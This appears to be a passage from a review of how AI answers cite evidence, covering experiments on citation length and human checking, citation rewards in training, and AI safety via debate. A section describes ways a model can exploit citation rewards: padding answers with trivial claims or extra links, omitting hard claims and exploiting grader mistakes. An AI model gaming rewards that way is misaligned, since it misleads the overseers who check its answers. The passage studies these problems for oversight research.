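| Answers | Chosen spans | 48 tokens | 35 seconds | 94.4% |

The paper's introduction reports a reduction in fact-checking effort of over 50 per cent. Checking time did fall by 53 per cent for the summaries, but it fell by only 41 per cent for the answers. Across both tasks the reduction was 46 per cent, closer to the "almost 50%" in the paper's conclusion.

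Checking time fell much less than the amount of cited text. At 240 words a minute, 2,153 tokens (about 1,600 words) would take nearly seven minutes to read, so annotators who finished in under a minute must have skimmed or searched. Reading the 48 tokens would take about nine seconds, but the check still took 35 seconds. A short citation removes most of the searching, but people still have to read the claim and decide whether the evidence establishes it.

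The experiment measured speed but not how many errors the annotators caught. The two methods also produced different texts, which may explain some of the difference in time.

For the summaries, shorter citations supported fewer sentences. Of 109 sentences that annotators had marked as unsupported, the researchers found that about 42 per cent had partial support. The missing detail was often in the same sentence of the source as the cited span, or in the one next to it. But citing whole documents left 27 per cent of the sentences in answers with no citation, while the span method left none.

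The method is slower and uses more computing power than writing an answer in one go, because each step needs at least one call to the model.

### Tracing a single phrase

A sentence can contain several facts. Suppose the assistant writes that leaks wasted 18 per cent less water in 2023 than in 2019 and that the utility replaced 40 km of mains, then cites three passages for the whole sentence. A reader who doubts only the 40 km figure still has to look through all three.

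*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader select any phrase in an answer and ask where it came from. Before the system looks for support, it rewrites the phrase so that it makes sense alone. In one example, the reader selects "They deserve to know what they are eating" from an answer about labelling genetically modified food. Because "they" refers to consumers, whom the answer named earlier, the system puts "consumers" into the statement.

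Next, a language model copies the source words that support the rewritten statement. Software locates those words in the source, allowing for small copying mistakes, and retries up to five times if it fails. If the answer already has citations, it searches only the cited text. The researchers also tried finding the source by comparing the model's internal representations of the two texts, but this was far less accurate.

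The method shortened citations enormously. The table counts content words, which exclude words such as "the" and "of".

| Task | How the answer was written | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | No citations (whole source) | 1,682 words | 32 words |
| Summaries | Attribute First | 33 words | 15 words |
| Answers | No citations (whole source) | 4,637 words | 38 words |
| Answers | Attribute First | 43 words | 17 words |

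Many of the short citations were incomplete. Hirsch and colleagues checked a small sample by hand, 20 examples of each kind. The full sources supported 91.5 per cent of the facts in ordinary summaries, but the extracted spans supported only 39.0 per cent. For answers to questions, the figures were 90.9 and 59.5 per cent. The spans often covered a detail but left out its subject. In one case they supported a list of issues without showing that the issues concerned a Supreme Court nomination.

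These failures come from the search method, because very short evidence is often enough. The researchers used a set of summaries in which people had marked the exact supporting words. To check one fact, a reader needed an average of 128 characters, or about 20 words. Checking a whole sentence took 231 characters when the citations led to exact spans and 7,227 when they led to whole documents. Checking one fact instead of a whole sentence therefore saves 45 per cent of the reading. The paper reports 54 per cent in its text because it compares the 128 characters with the wrong entry in its table.

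### When a sentence is too small a unit

Wang and colleagues argue that the push for ever shorter citations can backfire, because models cite less accurately when they may cite only single sentences. A fair test has to separate granularity from volume. If a model cites n units of k sentences each for a statement, the volume is

V = n × k

Two eight-sentence units contain eight times as much text as two single sentences, which would give them an unfair advantage in a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues therefore compared only statements with similar amounts of text.

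The researchers gave four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, 585 questions and other requests in English, along with the full source text. Software had divided the text into numbered units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models cited units by number and the wording of the text stayed the same, so only the size of the units changed. They grouped the resulting 60,976 statements by the number of sentences cited, in ranges such as 8 to 15.

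An LLM judge scored the citations for each statement. Precision (P) was the share of cited units that contained relevant information. Recall (R) was 1 if the units together fully supported the statement, 0.5 if they partly did and 0 if they did not. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Across the 16 combinations of four models and four ranges of volume, units of four to eight sentences scored best in 12, and units of 16 or 32 in the other four. The smallest available unit never scored best. When Llama-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences, for example, it scored 0.372 with single sentences and 0.667 with units of eight. Larger units did not make the answers noticeably less accurate. Moving each model from single sentences to its best unit size changed the correctness of its answers by −2.3 to +4.4 per cent.

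A single sentence may not be enough to support an answer. In one of the paper's examples, three neighbouring sentences together establish a relationship involving someone called Alberic III. One sentence names him, but the relationship depends on the others. When the model had to cite single sentences, it cited only the one with his name, which didn't support its correct answer. Citing only a later sentence would also have failed, because a reader couldn't tell from that sentence alone whom it was about. With larger units, all three sentences fell into the same unit and the model cited them together.

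### How far the objection goes

Some of the advantage of larger units may come from the scoring. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences that together fully support a claim, but only three of them are relevant. Scored as eight separate citations, they have a precision of 3/8 and an F1 score of 0.55. Scored as a single unit, they have a precision and F1 score of 1, because one relevant sentence is enough for the whole unit to count, even though the reader has the same text to read.

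Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their precision measure is more lenient with large units. They point out that recall doesn't depend on how the text is divided, and that it falls at the largest unit size in 14 of the 16 settings. This is good evidence against very large units but weaker evidence against single sentences, which score badly mainly because of low precision.

Grouping statements by the number of sentences cited can also put easy claims next to hard ones. With units of eight sentences, a statement falls in the 8 to 15 range only if the model cites exactly one unit. With single sentences, the model has to cite at least eight. Llama-70B did this for 339 statements but cited just two or three sentences for 1,253, so the 339 may have been unusually difficult to support. Difficulty is a less likely explanation for the gap in the range from 16 to 31 sentences, where the model scored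 0.398 with units of two sentences and 0.677 with units of four, because it had to combine several units in both cases.

The main analysis also leaves out every statement for which the model cited only one sentence, because larger units always contain more than one sentence. The results therefore provide little evidence about citing a single well-chosen sentence, which is what most people mean by a pinpoint citation. When Llama-70B cited two or three sentences, units of two scored 0.588 and single sentences 0.506, a fairly small difference.

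The study has other limits. The researchers prompted the models to cite single sentences but did not train them to do so, and training might reduce the penalty. Each model had the complete source, whereas a search agent may have only extracts. The automated judge and the researchers, who served as the human annotators, gave the same F1 score for 81 per cent of 200 statements.

The most worrying finding for readers comes from the 8 to 15 range, where models were free to cite many single sentences. They cited about nine per statement, and the judge considered only 30 to 39 per cent of them relevant. Checking nine short fragments from different parts of a document is much the same work for the reader as checking diffuse evidence.

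A paragraph of four to eight sentences would be easier to use. At 20 words a sentence, it would have 80 to 160 words and take 20 to 40 seconds to read. That is about as long as a 60-word quotation with some context on either side, so a claim cited this way is still locally checkable. Wang and colleagues make a good case against cutting evidence into isolated sentences, but their results are compatible with exact citation.

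A system could also cite the paragraph and highlight the key sentence. The model would cite the larger unit, which works better for it, and the reader would know where to look first. If the highlight left out some of the supporting text, the missing words would often be close by, as they were for many partly supported sentences in the Attribute First experiment. In the Alberic example, the reader would see his name and the relationship together whichever sentence the system highlighted.

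Wang and colleagues noticed something similar while annotating. When a citation covered one or two sentences, they often had to read beyond it to judge the claim. When it covered 16 or more, most of the work was finding the relevant part. They offer this as an impression, since they did not time themselves, and they regard the best size for human readers as an open question. None of these experiments compared showing a paragraph with one sentence highlighted to showing the paragraph or the sentence alone. Highlighting may also lead readers to assume that someone has already checked the claim.

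### Whether exact passages help people catch errors

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, measured how long people took and whether they noticed errors. Their interface puts an AI-written summary next to its source. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlights the matching passage in the source. A phrase without a link may have no basis in the source, and a linked passage can contradict the summary.

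The experiment used GPT-4's summaries of medical records. Twenty people each answered four questions about summaries with real errors, two with the links and two without. To answer correctly, they had to notice that the summary and the record disagreed. They got 70 per cent of the answers right with the links, in an average of 1.8 minutes, and 12.5 per cent right without them, in an average of 2.9 minutes.

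The low score without links is surprising, because a typical record was already on the screen and, at about 300 words, would have taken little more than a minute to read. People apparently relied on the summary anyway. They also didn't seem to realise how much the links helped, since they were about equally confident in their answers with and without them.

When doctors had already corrected the summaries, people answered 90 per cent of questions correctly with links and 75 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. They were still faster with the links.

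Experts reviewed 159 of the links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Each question in the experiment also directed people to the part of the summary that was wrong, which made errors easier to find than they would be for an overseer reading a long AI report without such a hint.

*HoT* (2025) found the opposite when it tested highlighted chains of thought. A model restates the question with the important facts marked, then marks the same facts where it uses them in its reasoning. All the evidence is in the question, so readers don't need to open outside documents. In the test, 63 students each judged whether ten answers were right, with at most two minutes per answer. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same answers without them.

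| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers caught | 55% | 72% |

The highlights made people faster and more willing to accept what they read, whether or not it was right. The researchers note that AI answers are usually right in practice, so highlights could still increase the total number of correct judgments. On these figures, they would do so if more than about 75 per cent of the answers were right. But an overseer's main job is often to find the wrong ones. If ten answers in a hundred were wrong, people would miss between four and five of them with highlights and about three without.

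The two experiments may have produced different results because they involved different kinds of error, though they also differed in their participants, materials and time limits. The errors in the medical summaries were mismatches with the source, and the links showed readers the two conflicting passages. The highlighted answers came from arithmetic and reading problems, in which a model can pick out the right facts and then reason badly from them. Highlighting those facts would make the answer look careful without exposing the mistake. This fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer.

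Speed alone is a poor measure of a citation format. The annotators in the Attribute First experiment may have worked faster because they spent less time searching, or because the highlighted spans reassured them. A test with known errors would distinguish between these explanations.

### When people have the evidence but don't act on it

People who check documents for a living say they want exact passages. In Fang and colleagues' survey of peer reviewers, 47.3 per cent said that checking citations took substantial mental effort. Asked how software could help, 13.8 per cent suggested ways to view the cited source alongside the manuscript, such as a pop-up card or sidebar.

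Lin and colleagues work with journalists on a database of more than 1.5 million pages of police records. The journalists often review documents dozens of pages long by hand to confirm what a model extracted, so the team had a practical reason to find short passages. An engineer on the project built a keyword search that made review seven times faster, but it missed relevant passages and returned many irrelevant ones.

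The BLIP system looks for a small set of sentences from which a model gives the same answer as it did from the whole document. It stops when removing any one of the remaining sentences would change the answer. In tests on longer documents, the passages it found were about 3 to 5 per cent of the full text.

Eight people then used these passages to judge answers about police, legal, scientific and financial documents. They rated the passages' usefulness at 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary search for similar text. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the search results. Without any passages, people typically tried two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches. One participant asked for long passages to have their key sentences highlighted, much like the paragraph format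 described above.

These are opinions from a very small group, and Lin and colleagues did not report how long people took or how many errors they caught. BLIP also guarantees only that the model gives the same answer from the passage alone. If the model misread a sentence in the full document, it may misread that sentence in the passage too. The passage would still help a careful reader by showing exactly what the model had misread, but it would not prove that the answer was right.

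In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) found that more detailed evidence can change people's opinions without changing what they do. Their interface breaks an AI answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, then matches them to show which claims in the answer have no support and which claims from the papers the answer has left out. They compared it with an ordinary interface in which clicking on a sentence displayed the exact source text. Because both interfaces gave people exact passages, the experiment tested what the claim-by-claim matching added.

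The participants were 26 researchers from NASA, who edited AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. Each of them used both interfaces.

| | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

People trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they did not edit its drafts more heavily. The small difference in how closely their final text matched the drafts could easily be chance. More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit (the instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task), and some complained that the system was slow. One said the limit made them depend on the AI more and check less. Others found the interface cluttered.

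Editing was measured by how many words people changed, not by whether the changes corrected anything, so a researcher who fixed one false number would score almost the same as one who left it alone. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, mostly for things like finishing too fast or typing nonsense, so the remaining participants were probably more careful than average. The result still matters for the design of oversight, because a more detailed warning may only make people uneasy if they have too little time to act on it.

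Some people also prefer to look for evidence their own way. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a laboratory study in which 15 people examined claims in AI answers about scientific papers. For comparison with the researchers' own design, participants used ChatDOC, which answers questions about documents and links its answers to places in them. Most people ignored the citation already attached to the claim and instead scanned the papers, asked ChatDOC questions about them, and followed the links in its replies. A precise citation can go unused if readers don't expect it to take them to the right place.

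### What current products show

Products differ in how exactly they cite. ChatDOC links to places inside the source document. Martin-Boyle and colleagues modelled their ordinary interface, which shows the exact source text for each sentence, on how commercial AI products cite. But many citations, such as those from one of the interfaces to OpenAI's web search, still lead only to a whole page. Anthropic's search tool falls in between, providing extracts of up to 150 characters.

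Hirsch and colleagues found that a reader needs, on average, 128 characters to check one fact and 231 to check a whole sentence. A reader would need nearly 500 to check a paragraph of four sentences. An extract of 150 characters can therefore settle a simple question, such as how many kilometres of mains the utility replaced, but will often be too short for a sentence that combines several facts.

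## Training models to cite exact passages

The systems described so far mostly use prompts and software to get exact citations from a model. Developers can also reward good citations during training. The model then learns whatever raises the reward, which may not make its answers easier to check.

### The first trained systems

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. They had the model collect quotations as it browsed so that raters could judge its answers without doing their own research. To save a quotation, the model had to copy text from the page it had open. Software confirmed that the text was on the page and recorded it with the page's title and domain. When the model stopped browsing, it wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations.

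Raters compared two answers to the same question. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the quotations supported each claim, and then said which answer was better overall. A comparison took about ten minutes on average. But the reward model learned only from the overall verdict, so poor support lowered the reward only if it changed which answer the rater preferred. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the detailed ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

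The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward score. In 56 per cent of comparisons, raters preferred the chosen answers to ones people wrote using the same browser.

Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages a model to pick quotations that raters will find convincing, even if those quotations misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Raters did not see what the model had left out. The model also sometimes used poor sources. When asked whether people succeed if they dream of doing something and make a wish, for example, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

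In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) gave DeepMind's GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, the narrower task of supporting each answer with a single quotation. As the model wrote the quotation, software limited it to text that appeared in the source, so it could not invent one. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply to the question and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers. The reward model learned to predict both the ratings and the preferences, so its training included direct judgments of whether the quotation supported the answer.

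The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported. Each column covers about 120 questions, with a margin of error of six to eight points.

| How the system produced the answer | Factual questions | Requests for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First answer after training on good examples | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| First answer after reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best of 16 or 64 answers, chosen by the reward model | 80.0% | 66.9% |

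The researchers trained GopherCite to answer every question, but software replaced an answer with "I don't know" if its reward score fell below a threshold. When they set the threshold so that the system answered 70 per cent of questions, more than 90 per cent of its factual answers and more than 80 per cent of its explanations were plausible and supported. Developers can make such a system more or less cautious by changing the threshold, without retraining it.

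The reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the document, to match what raters saw, so its scores could not reflect whether the surrounding text changed the quotation's meaning. Supported answers could also be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, raters found 59.3 per cent of answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that if no page says Red Bull does not give people wings, the model has nothing to quote for the true answer.

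### From the right paper to the right sentence

Newer rewards differ in how exact a citation has to be. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for finding the right paper. Software removes a citation from a published article, and the model searches a database of scientific literature for the missing source. The reward is 1 if the model picks the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise. After training on 350 passages, a four-billion-parameter model found the right paper for 59.8 per cent of 299 test passages, up from 49.4 per cent.

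The model can choose only papers that its search has returned, so it cannot invent one. But it gets the full reward without identifying a supporting passage, even if the paper contains none. A model trained this way on articles that miscite the 1980 letter about addiction would earn its reward by repeating the mistake. Choi and colleagues present their method as a first stage, to which developers would add a check that the cited paper supports the claim.

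FineRef checks support, though its citations still point to whole retrieved passages. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineRef*, train a model to work in three steps:

1. It writes an answer with citations.
2. It labels each citation as correct, mismatched (the passage doesn't support the sentence) or irrelevant (the passage supports the sentence but has no bearing on the question).
3. It rewrites the answer to correct the errors it has found.

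Two small specialist models provide the correct labels. One scores whether a passage supports a sentence, and the other judges relevance. Two people checked a sample of 400 test questions and agreed with more than 90 per cent of the labels.

The model first learns from examples to write an answer, label each citation and rewrite the answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards each step separately. Each label earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, averaged over all citations, so eight right out of ten would earn (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. The first answer and the rewritten one each earn +1 if their citations and content both reach a set standard, and −1 otherwise. The rewritten answer earns another +1 if it is at least as good as the first in both respects. The model can earn this extra reward by changing nothing, so the reward mainly discourages harmful corrections.

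On ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers, a model with seven billion parameters reached a citation F1 score of 84.9, compared with 81.5 for CaLF, the best earlier method. It also included slightly more of the expected facts (43.1 per cent against 41.7). In a separate test, leaving out the reinforcement learning lowered citation F1 from 85.2 to 80.6.

*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to follow each sentence of its answer with the document and sentence numbers of its evidence. The model also labels whether it quoted each source sentence, summarized it, or drew an inference from it. In the leak example, the model would cite the two sentences that give the yearly losses and label both as the basis for an inference, so the reader would know to expect a calculation.

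Software grades the model against reference answers, whose citations GPT-4o proposed and human experts checked. One part of the reward measures how closely each sentence resembles a sentence in the reference answer. The other is an F1 score for the citations, which must match the reference in document, sentence and label. This grading is inexpensive and consistent, but strict. If the report gives the 2023 figure both on page 47 and in its summary, but the reference answer cites only page 47, a citation to the summary earns no credit.

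| Training | Citation F1 | Similarity to the reference answer (BLEU) | LLM judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 50.5 | 41.8 | 2.62 |
| Examples, then both rewards | 51.2 | 42.2 | 3.14 |
| Examples, then the citation reward alone | 60.3 | 24.6 | 2.71 |
| Examples, then the similarity reward alone | 24.7 | 11.9 | 2.20 |

The original model had a citation F1 of 32.5, so nearly all of the improvement in citations came from the examples. The combined reward mainly raised the judge's overall rating. Rewarding citations alone produced much better citations, and a developer who looked only at citation scores would have chosen that version, but its answers became much less similar to the reference text.

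### Testing whether the cited text is enough

A different way to grade a citation is to take away everything else and see whether the cited text is enough. REFACT trains a model to copy facts word for word into its reasoning before it answers a question about a long document. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *REFACT*, calculate the reward as

R = 0.1 × format + 0.5 × accuracy + 0.1 × traceability + 0.3 × answerability

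Format covers things like correctly placed tags. Accuracy means the final answer is right, and traceability means the copied text appears among the known supporting facts for the question. To test answerability, a second model, GPT-4o, receives only the copied text and has to work out the correct answer from it. A correct answer therefore scores at most 0.7 if its quotations are genuine but not sufficient to answer the question.

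The answerability test matters because a quotation can be genuine but useless. For the study's larger model, with eight billion parameters, adding the traceability reward to the format and accuracy rewards lowered the average answer score from 57.5 to 56.5. Adding the answerability reward as well raised it to 58.4. The smaller model showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

Training also reduced the average number of facts the eight-billion-parameter model copied per question from 22 to 7, and raised the F1 score of its copied text against the known supporting facts from 41.2 to 51.0. The reward has no term for length, so Jin and colleagues attribute the shorter reasoning to the model learning to copy only what it needs. But the model had first learned from a stronger model's selective examples, and the comparison does not separate the effect of those examples from the effect of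 the reward.

REFACT has two weaknesses as a source of citations for overseers. The quotations are in the model's reasoning, which a product may not show to its users. Also, GPT-4o might be able to answer a question without the evidence, so inadequate evidence could pass its check. Developers could reduce this risk by first testing GPT-4o without evidence and leaving out the questions it can still answer.

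SelfCite needs no second model or reference answers. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use the probability that the model itself would write a given statement:

reward = log p(statement | cited text alone) − log p(statement | source without the cited text)

The first term is high if the cited text is enough to produce the statement. The second is low if the model needs the cited text to produce it. Suppose the model would write the sentence about leaks with a probability of 0.2 given only the passage on page 47, and 0.01 given only the rest of the report. With natural logarithms, the reward is log(0.2 / 0.01), or about 3.0. If the model cited an irrelevant passage instead, the two probabilities might be reversed, and the reward would be about −3.0.

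This formula does not favour short citations. If the model cites the whole report, the first probability might still be 0.2, but the second might fall to 0.001 because no text is left to support the statement. The reward rises to 5.3, more than the model gets for citing the exact passage. Repetition causes a similar problem. If the report also gives the figure in its summary, removing page 47 barely changes the probability of the statement, so the model earns a higher reward by citing both places, although the reader needs only one.

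The researchers therefore had to control length separately. For each statement, the model proposed up to ten different citations. Software discarded any longer than 384 tokens (about 290 words), unless it was a single sentence, and kept the remaining one with the highest reward. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the selected citations to its original ones. Because the selected citations were often a little longer, the model could have learned simply to cite more text. To prevent this, they added random nearby sentences to the original citation whenever it was shorter.

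The table shows the results without this balancing. The scores are for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, and the lengths are averages over all five test sets.

| Version | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Trained on 2,000 questions, with balancing | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| Trained on 2,000 questions, without balancing | 60.5 | 152.9 |
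| Trained on 8,000 questions, with balancing | 64.4 | 195.2 |

Training raised citation F1 across all five test sets from 73.8 to 77.9, as judged by GPT-4o, but the trained model also cited 27 per cent more text than the original. With four times as much training, citations more than doubled in length and most of the gain on HotpotQA disappeared. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the model had drifted away from the examples and was picking up biases in them. Balancing the examples evidently did not remove the tendency to cite more.

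### An illustrative reward that counts reading

A developer could instead make reading part of the reward. The following formula is an invented example, not a published method:

reward = share of claims supported − 0.01 for every 1,000 words the checker must read

Suppose a question requires ten claims. Answers A and B both make all ten, nine of which are supported. A cites 60 words per claim, and B cites 5,000. Answer C makes only the seven easiest claims, all of them supported, and cites 60 words per claim.

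| Answer | Claims supported | Words to read | Reward | Reward when dividing by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 600 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 50,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| C | 7 of 7 | 420 | 0.996 | 0.696 |

The formula correctly ranks A above B, which citation precision and recall cannot do. But it ranks C first, and a model trained on it would learn to leave out anything difficult. A ranks first if the number of supported claims is divided by the ten claims the question requires instead of by the number the answer makes.

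The developer also has to count only the required claims. Otherwise C could add ten trivial claims, each with a 60-word quotation, and score 17/10 − 0.01, or about 1.69.

Even then, an unsupported claim lowers the reward no more than a missing one, so the model may as well guess. If the developer also subtracts 0.1 for each unsupported claim, A falls to 0.794 and still scores higher than C. Ignoring the small penalty for reading, a claim now raises the expected reward only if it is more likely than not to be supported. This would train the model to hold back when it is unsure, which GopherCite did only through a threshold added after training.

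The penalty for reading is hard to set. At 0.01 per 1,000 words, one more supported claim offsets the penalty for 10,000 words, or about 42 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. Few users would read that much more for one supported claim. At 0.1 per 1,000 words, a supported claim offsets about four minutes of reading, and B's reward falls to −4.1.

A penalty of 1 per 1,000 quoted words would be too high. Another 60 words of context would lower the reward by 0.06, while a supported claim adds 0.1, so including the context would raise the expected reward only if it increased the chance of support by more than 60 percentage points. The model would learn to cut its quotations too short to be understood.

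### How models can exploit citation rewards

The fixed list of required claims is the main remedy for answers that leave out the hard parts. GenProve takes its list from the reference answer and averages its citation reward over that answer's sentences, so a reference sentence with no counterpart in the model's answer scores zero. This works only for questions that already have a good reference answer. For an open research question, somebody would first have to decide what a complete answer should cover, and a poor list would penalise a model for useful claims that whoever wrote the list had not thought of.

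Questions with a single correct answer allow a simpler safeguard. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a reward for search agents in which the score for evidence counts only if the final answer is right:

R = (1 − α) × A + α × A × E

Here A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, E is the evidence score relative to the best of several attempts at the same question, and α sets how much the evidence counts. If α is 0.3, a correct answer scores between 0.7 and 1, depending on E. A wrong answer scores 0, however many easy claims it supports.

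A model can also avoid a failed check by leaving the citation off a hard claim. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a deep research agent, addresses this in its reward. An LLM judge reads all the extracts cited for a claim together and gives the claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation gets 0 if the judge decides that it needs one and 1 if it doesn't, so the model could still raise its average by adding obvious statements.

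This kind of padding is hard to filter out by form alone. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another method for training research agents, has a citation-format reward that discounts cited claims shorter than four words or 18 characters, but "The utility publishes an annual report" would pass. A better remedy is to compare the content with what the question requires. GenProve's similarity reward averages over the sentences the model wrote, so an extra sentence that resembles nothing in the reference answer scores zero and lowers the average. GenProve's other reward discourages omissions.

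Models can pad answers with citations as well as claims, and some rewards encourage this. The same format reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* rises with the number of different valid sources, up to six. All else equal, going from one source to six can add up to 0.17 to a score with a maximum of 1. This part of the reward checks that the sources appear in the search results, not that they support any claims. Rewarding more sources may be reasonable for a long report, which should draw on several, but a model could also earn this reward by adding unnecessary links.

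*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, penalizes answers with more than 3.5 citations per source, which it calls "citation stuffing". This discourages a model from citing the same source repeatedly, but an answer with twelve links to twelve pages has a ratio of 1 and escapes the penalty. A penalty based on the amount of text cited would cover both kinds of answer.

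Any grader that reads only the quotation can miss that it was taken out of context. Suppose the model quotes "losses fell by 18 per cent" from page 47, but the sentence before it limits the figure to one district. GopherCite's reward model could not have detected this. During training, developers can give the grader the surrounding paragraph or the entire document. A person doesn't have time to read 200 pages for each citation, but software can, and the model would then learn to choose quotations that remain accurate in context.

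Reading the whole cited document does not help when the missing context is in a different document. A model might quote a study without mentioning several others that failed to replicate it. Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both suggest debate as a remedy, with a second model looking for evidence against the claim.

A citation may also have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. GopherCite wrote its answer first and then chose a quotation for it, and Menick and colleagues say their method does not guarantee that the evidence reflects the model's reasons. Such a quotation can still establish the claim, so the order hardly matters to an overseer who only wants to know whether the claim has support. It matters more if the model answered from memory and then searched for a passage that seemed to support the answer, because it may have passed over others that did not.

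One remedy is to make the model select its evidence before it writes, as the Attribute First method does, or copy the evidence into its reasoning, as REFACT does. SelfCite tests whether a statement depends on the passage it cites by removing that passage. If the model is just as likely to make the statement without it, the passage probably wasn't the reason for the statement. The test can wrongly flag a good citation when the source repeats the same information elsewhere.

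All of these remedies depend on a grader, and a model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. GopherCite showed a hint of this. When the version trained by reinforcement learning chose from more candidates, raters found a smaller share of its explanations plausible, although the chosen answers had higher reward scores. A partial safeguard is to measure progress with a different grader from the one used in training. Peng and colleagues used one model to score support during training and another, with a different design and training data, for the final test. If both graders make the same kind of mistake, only people who check a sample of the citations themselves will find it.

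### Whether published rewards count reading time

At least one published reward does penalise long evidence. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* trains a model to pick out the useful parts of retrieved passages. The 2025 paper gives the extract a length score based on

1 − (length of the extract / length of the retrieved passages)

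The extract gets full marks if this fraction is above a threshold. Below the threshold, the score falls as the extract gets longer. Because the measure is relative to the length of the source, a 500-word extract from 50,000 words scores the same as a five-word extract from 500, although it takes a hundred times as long to read. The extract is also meant to help a model write an answer rather than to help a person check one.

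Other rewards discourage surplus text indirectly. If GenProve's reference answer cites two sentences and the model cites those two plus eight more, precision falls to 2/10 and the F1 score to 0.33. But adding a long sentence lowers the score no more than adding a short one. SelfCite's limit of 384 tokens removes the longest citations but treats citations of 40 and 380 tokens the same. *MCite-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, rewarding a model for keeping the important evidence in view as it crops an image and then for citing a precise region. Unlike the illustrative reward, none of these methods penalizes the total number of words a person would have to read.

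Whether any of these rewards saves people time is still unknown. People took ten minutes per comparison in WebGPT, but Nakano and colleagues did not compare this with the time needed to judge answers without quotations. Menick and colleagues argue that exact quotations allow faster checking, but their results cover raters' judgments of the answers, not the time raters spent. The main results for FineRef, GenProve, REFACT and SelfCite are automatic scores. Annotators in the Attribute First experiment checked short citations faster, but that system relied on prompts, with no reward for shorter reading.

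In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of a model to give supported answers, but the reward for only one copy would include a penalty for how much text a checker has to read. People would then check answers from both copies, including some with errors planted by the researchers. The researchers would record how long people took and how many errors they caught.

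## Debate and other methods that narrow what a judge must check

In a debate, a second AI system looks for the evidence that the first has left out and shows it to the judge.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most useful true information. The debate is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can confirm this claim for any particular setting.

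### How a debate reduces an argument to one step

The full case for an answer may include thousands of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only one line of argument through them. An opponent needs to expose just one flaw to defeat an argument, so it attacks the weakest step. The judge then has to settle only that step.

Suppose an AI system claims that leaks wasted 18 per cent less water in 2023 than in 2019, and cites twelve web pages. The debate rules require this system, the defender, to say first what its claim rests on. It names two pages and drops the other ten. One of the two puts losses in 2019 at 20.0 million cubic metres, and the other puts losses in 2023 at 16.4 million.

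The challenger accepts the 2019 figure and the arithmetic but objects that the 2023 figure leaves out the northern district, and quotes a footnote that mentions the omission. The defender replies that the footnote belongs to a different table on the same page. The judge now has to decide which table the footnote belongs to. The exchange might take 200 words, and the footnote and table another 120. At 240 words a minute, the judge can read all of this in 80 seconds, compared with 250 minutes for the twelve pages.

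The judge accepts the 2019 figure without checking it because the challenger didn't dispute it. This is reasonable only if the challenger has read the pages, is about as capable as the defender, and has an incentive to win.

Debate can also reduce how much of a very long argument the judge must check. Suppose the 2023 figure is the sum of readings from 1,024 zones of the city. The defender gives a subtotal for each half, and the challenger says which subtotal is wrong. The defender then splits that half again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single zone. The judge has checked only ten additions and one meter reading. Irving and colleagues use the same halving procedure to count prime numbers. They also prove that, if the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, debate could let a judge capable only of quick checks settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class that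 includes perfect play in many board games. If a single system presents a proof without an opponent, the same judge can settle only problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

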